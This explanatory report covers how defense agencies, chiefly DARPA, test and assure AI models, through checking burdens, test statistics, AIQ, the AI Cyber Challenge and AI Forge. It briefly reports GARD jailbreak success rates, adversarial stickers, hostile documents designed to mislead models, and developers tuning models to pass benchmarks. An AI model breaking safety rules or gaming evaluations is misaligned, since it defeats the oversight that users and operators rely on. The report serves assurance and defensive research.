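Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that people could easily check what a language model writes. He argued that people tend to equate fluent language with rationality and may therefore overestimate a model. The Decoder reports that he also pointed to the high cognitive load of checking output by hand, and called for reliable ways to validate it automatically before anyone uses it.

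Checking a model's report for errors can take up all the time the model saves. If an analyst needs four hours to write a report with 50 factual statements, and three minutes to check each statement in the model's version, checking takes two and a half hours and she saves an hour and a half. If each check takes five minutes, checking takes more than four hours, and she would have been faster writing the report herself. She will be strongly tempted to check only the statements that look odd, which would miss most hallucinations.

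Review may also get worse as models get better. Suppose a model makes 10 false statements in every 100, and an alert reviewer catches 9 of them. A newer model makes only 2, but the reviewer has grown used to finding nothing, reads faster, and catches 1. Readers get one false statement per 100 in both cases, although the newer model makes a fifth as many. Turek described a related effect from DARPA's research on explainable AI. People whose first experiences with a system went well tended to trust it too much, and those whose first experiences went badly tended to trust it too little. He suggested planning users' early experiences so that their level of trust is about right. An agency could also keep reviewers alert by planting known errors in the drafts, much as airports insert false images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check.

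Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek at CSIS, said that a model's explanation often bears no resemblance to the real cause of its answer. Turek agreed that true explanations were hard to get, and added that people also make up their reasons after the fact. But a colleague can at least ask an analyst for her notes and trace them back to the reports she read.

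Hostile authors make review even harder. Tests usually measure error rates on ordinary questions, but an intelligence agency collects documents written by its enemies, and some of those documents may be designed to mislead a model. Researchers on a DARPA program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) developed attacks that broke the safety rules of open-source models almost every time. The attacks succeeded 87 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and 50 percent against GPT-4, according to GovCon Wire. Those models are now old, and breaking a safety rule is different from inserting a false fact into a summary. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that a model will be as accurate on an enemy's documents as it was on ordinary questions.

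Review works best where a check is quick and the answer is clear. Software can confirm in a second that a cited report exists, which would catch the invented papers that Turek complained about. Confirming that the report supports the sentence takes longer, but a person can do it if the model cites the exact passage. Omissions are the hardest to catch. If a summary leaves out the one report that mentioned a minefield, all its sentences and citations can still be correct. The reviewer would have to read the original reports to notice, and the model was supposed to save her that work. An office can't check every summary this way, but it can check a random sample to estimate how often its summaries miss something important.

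## Measuring and guaranteeing how an AI will behave

An office can learn how often a model makes mistakes on one kind of work by checking a random sample of it. It is harder to know how well the model will do on other kinds of work, or on documents that an enemy has tampered with. Tompkins said little in print about this problem in AI.

In her written statement of April 2022, Tompkins said that DARPA had put more emphasis on testing technology in the "messy real-world environments" where it has to work. She was referring to technology in general, not AI specifically. In her opening remarks to the Senate Armed Services Committee the same day, she said DARPA was creating tests that ran "faster than real time and with the assistance of AI" and explored thousands of use cases and missions. Such tests could be very useful, but someone would first have to show that the AI simulates missions accurately.

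Quantum Benchmarking, a program outside AI, gives a better idea of the kind of measurement Tompkins valued. It was meant to supply the yardsticks that she said quantum computing lacked. She noted that one existing metric, the number of interacting qubits (a quantum computer's basic units), might have little to do with performance on many applications. She also accepted that the program might show that quantum computers are of little use for some purposes.

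The other program developed processors with built-in defenses against hacking. DARPA let hundreds of security researchers attack the prototypes, and Tompkins reported that the designs gave robust protection against known classes of vulnerability. She was right to limit the claim to known classes, because the researchers could only try attacks they had thought of.

While Tompkins was director, DARPA began two efforts relevant to AI assurance. AI Quantified (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. The AI Cyber Challenge had AI systems find and repair flaws in software, and a computer could check much of their work. Tompkins praised the Challenge to AFCEA, but she has no known published remarks on AIQ.

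### What a clean test record proves

Testing is the usual way to get assurance. Let p be the chance that a system fails any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

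Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If the system fails once in 30,000 tests, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,300, and the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

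The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work. Suppose the truck-finding program makes no mistakes on 30,000 photographs taken in clear weather, but a tenth of its real work is in dust, where it fails 5 percent of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate the tests seemed to rule out. The bound was correct, but it applied only to clear weather. Adding 20 dusty photographs wouldn't help much, because even if the program got them all right, its failure rate in dust could still be about 14 percent.

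The tests also have to be independent. A tester might write 300 questions and reword each one 100 ways to reach 30,000. If the model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 30,000 tests provide little more evidence than 300 would. And when the developer updates the model, the old results are for a system no longer in use.

An adversary makes the problem worse because he can search for inputs that cause failures. A model that fails on one input in a million has a 97 percent chance of passing 30,000 random tests. But an adversary who has a copy of the model and tries 1,000 random inputs a second will find a failure in about 17 minutes on average. He can then use that input every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100 percent. At CSIS, Turek gave the example of a specially designed sticker that makes a program mistake a tank for a school bus. Testing the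 program on ordinary photographs of tanks, however many, would not reveal that weakness.

Even without an enemy, developers can spoil a test by tuning their models to pass it. A workshop announcement from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists this among the reasons that current benchmarks have become less dependable, along with models that interact with their surroundings and adapt to feedback. The usual statistics assume a passive system and an unchanging situation.

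### AI Quantified

Turek had said that benchmarks often fail to predict performance in use, and at CSIS he called better evaluation one of the field's most important problems, particularly for critical decisions. Two months later, DARPA announced AIQ. Its program manager, Patrick Shafto, said in DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) that evaluators quiz AI systems as they would a person. A person who answers a question correctly will usually also get a reworded version right, but Shafto saw no reason to expect this of a model.

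DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out the hypothesis that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modeling, will make it possible to quantify what an AI can do, with guarantees. It also attributes some apparent surprises, such as abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, to poor scoring. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time. If a larger model gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, it gets 59 percent of whole answers right. Counting only whole answers makes this improvement look like a leap, although accuracy per digit less than doubled.

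AIQ has three levels:

- **Specific problems.** Researchers test a model on some questions and predict its results on similar ones that they have held back.
- **Classes of problems.** They predict how well it handles a whole kind of task, and how its skills combine. A model that can translate and can summarize may or may not be able to summarize a foreign report.
- **Natural classes.** They work backward from the task to the design of the model. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would do better at logical reasoning.

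One mathematical tool that DARPA suggested for specific problems is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. If f(x) is the score the model gives to input x, the limit is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

Suppose the program reports a truck when the score is above 0.5, and it gives one photograph a score of 0.8. The score would have to fall by 0.3 before the answer changed. If L, the limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance between images, is 2, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every image within a distance of 0.15, even one that an enemy designed. Random testing can't provide that guarantee. But if L is 3,000, the guarantee only covers a distance of 0.0001, which might be less than the change made by a speck of dust. Large models can be very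 sensitive to small changes, so the hard part is proving a limit low enough to be useful.

DARPA split the work between teams that develop the mathematics and teams that test it on full-scale models, and no organization could do both. It planned two 18-month phases. SRI International won a $1,768,725 contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build the test system, MAGNET, which is meant to generate difficult problems unlike those the models have seen. Researchers at Maryland and New York University have $1.8 million from DARPA for closely related work on whether language models stay accurate when users reword a question or attackers try to trick them, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers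 Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

The target for specific problems is a prediction within 5 percent of the test result. That would help an office choose between models, but it is too loose for critical work. If researchers predict 99.5 percent accuracy and the model achieves 95 percent, they have met the target even though the model makes ten times as many mistakes as predicted. Meeting the target also doesn't mean the model performs well, since AIQ could succeed completely by showing that a model will be right 70 percent of the time.

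Early results concern testing models with fewer questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which AIQ funded, presents a method for predicting a model's benchmark scores from a few of its answers and the recorded answers of other models. The other models don't need to have answered the same questions, because the method also compares responses to similar ones. Across 93 models and 18 tasks, scoring one answer per task gave an average error of 29 percentage points. Combining the new method with existing ones cut that to about 13. With eight answers per task, the combination cut the error from about 9 points to 7, although the new method alone did slightly worse than scoring the eight answers.

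This is useful because running every model on every benchmark is very expensive. But Helm and colleagues predict benchmark scores, not performance in use. Their proof that the method is efficient also assumes that the new model is drawn at random from the same population as the old ones. A model with a new design, the kind an agency would most want to know about, might not fit that assumption.

In July 2026 Shafto reviewed AIQ's first year at a workshop in Seoul. He wrote in his abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", but he pointed to "promising avenues" toward guarantees. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), his talk included work on using AI to translate the teams' theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.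 Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but MAGNET still has to test whether the assumptions fit a real model. AIQ has no published guarantee for a large model in military use.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a task with checkable answers. Entrants built systems that found and repaired security flaws in open-source software without human help. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to their models. Speaking at CSIS before the competition, Turek guessed that good entries would combine language models with older methods that use explicit rules to analyze a program's code.

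He was broadly right. The finalists used language models alongside tools such as fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A language model could read the code, suggest where a flaw might be and write inputs likely to trigger it. A crash was evidence of a real flaw. The model could then draft a patch, and the system could try again if the patch failed.

The organizers could check a reported flaw without relying on the model's claims, by running the program on the submitted input to see whether it triggered the flaw. To check a patch, they rebuilt the program, ran the same input again, and then tested the program's normal functions. Those tests would catch a patch that stopped a feature from crashing by deleting it, which is the easiest way to stop the crash.

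DARPA announced the final results in August 2025. Of the flaws the organizers had planted, the systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for those. Each competition task cost about $152 on average, which covers running the systems but not the years of work or the millions of dollars in prizes. Models have improved a lot since then, so a similar contest today would probably produce better figures.

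Checks like these greatly reduce how much anyone has to trust the model. Suppose a poor model writes 100 patches and only 20 are good. If the checks pass all the good patches and reject 79 of the 80 bad ones, users receive 21 patches, and 20 of them work. If the checks reject only half of the bad ones, users receive 60 patches, and 40 of them are bad. The model is the same in both cases, so most of the assurance has to come from the checks.

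The checks confirm the flaws a system finds much better than they reveal the ones it misses. Planting flaws helps because the organizers know how many they planted. Nobody knows the total number of real flaws, so the 18 found could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Many military judgments can't be checked by running them again, as a program can. An officer may need to know whether the people in a convoy are soldiers or refugees, or whether an enemy's exercise is cover for an attack. A computer can check that the coordinates in a model's answer match the map and that the aircraft has enough fuel, but it can't check what the enemy intends. The truth may come out only after the officer has acted, and sometimes it never does, for example because a strike destroyed the evidence along with the convoy.

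### Assurance in 2026

In June 2026, after Tompkins had left, DARPA launched a broader program on these problems, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation. It is working closely with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three research areas: making AI systems understandable to the people who operate them, keeping the systems under control, and making them withstand deliberate attack. AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges, which the program will revisit every six months. University teams will do the work in 12-month projects, according to GovSignals.

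The announcement argues, much as Tompkins did, that commercial developers neglect some national security problems because the solutions have no immediate market. On control, it aims for "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model behaves reliably within bounds, a more modest goal than AIQ's guaranteed performance. Revisiting the challenges every six months makes sense because models change quickly, but a difficult theorem that takes three years to prove may not fit easily into 12-month projects.

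Guarantees are easier to get for ordinary software than for AI models. At CSIS in 2024, Turek said earlier DARPA programs had shown that researchers could prove software correct mathematically, and that companies such as Amazon had adopted the methods. A newer program, PROVERS, was trying to make them usable by developers at defense companies who don't have a PhD in computer science. He also described a concept in which an AI would write code together with a proof that the code is correct, which a computer could verify, but said DARPA had not yet invested in it.

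Such a proof could show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input, including inputs an enemy would choose, where random testing fails. That would be a step toward the software "completely secure by design" that Tompkins asked the senators to imagine in 2022, although it would rule out only one kind of flaw.

A proof like this applies only to the software, not to the model that wrote it. A proof that passes the checker is valid even if the model is dishonest or makes mistakes most of the time, so it is no evidence that the model would summarize an intelligence report accurately. People still have to decide which properties to prove, and a program with no memory errors can still send a message to the wrong address.

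Guarantees may be unattainable for general-purpose models themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced models will behave. One obstacle is the models' size and complexity, which better mathematics might overcome. The other is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do. Nobody can write one for "a good intelligence summary", because analysts disagree about what it should contain.

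Scientists at the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley still wanted quantitative guarantees, because testing a finished system may not be enough when safety depends on it. The *Singapore Consensus* is more convincing because its goal is more modest. Even if developers can prove very little about a model, they can try to prove things about the code it writes, or about the ordinary software that surrounds and contains the model. DARPA had already done something similar in its Assured Autonomy program. Researchers there built a machine learning system that avoids other aircraft, a task for which an engineer can specify the minimum distance exactly. They sought guarantees about the system's performance and safety limits, and tested it on a real plane.

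A military could use the same approach with a drone whose model it doesn't fully trust. A small, verified program could block any command that would take the drone outside an agreed area. The guarantee would depend on accurate position data and working controls, so an enemy who faked the GPS signal might still get the drone to leave the area. Inside the area, the model could still mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher, and someone would have to decide whether to let it choose targets.
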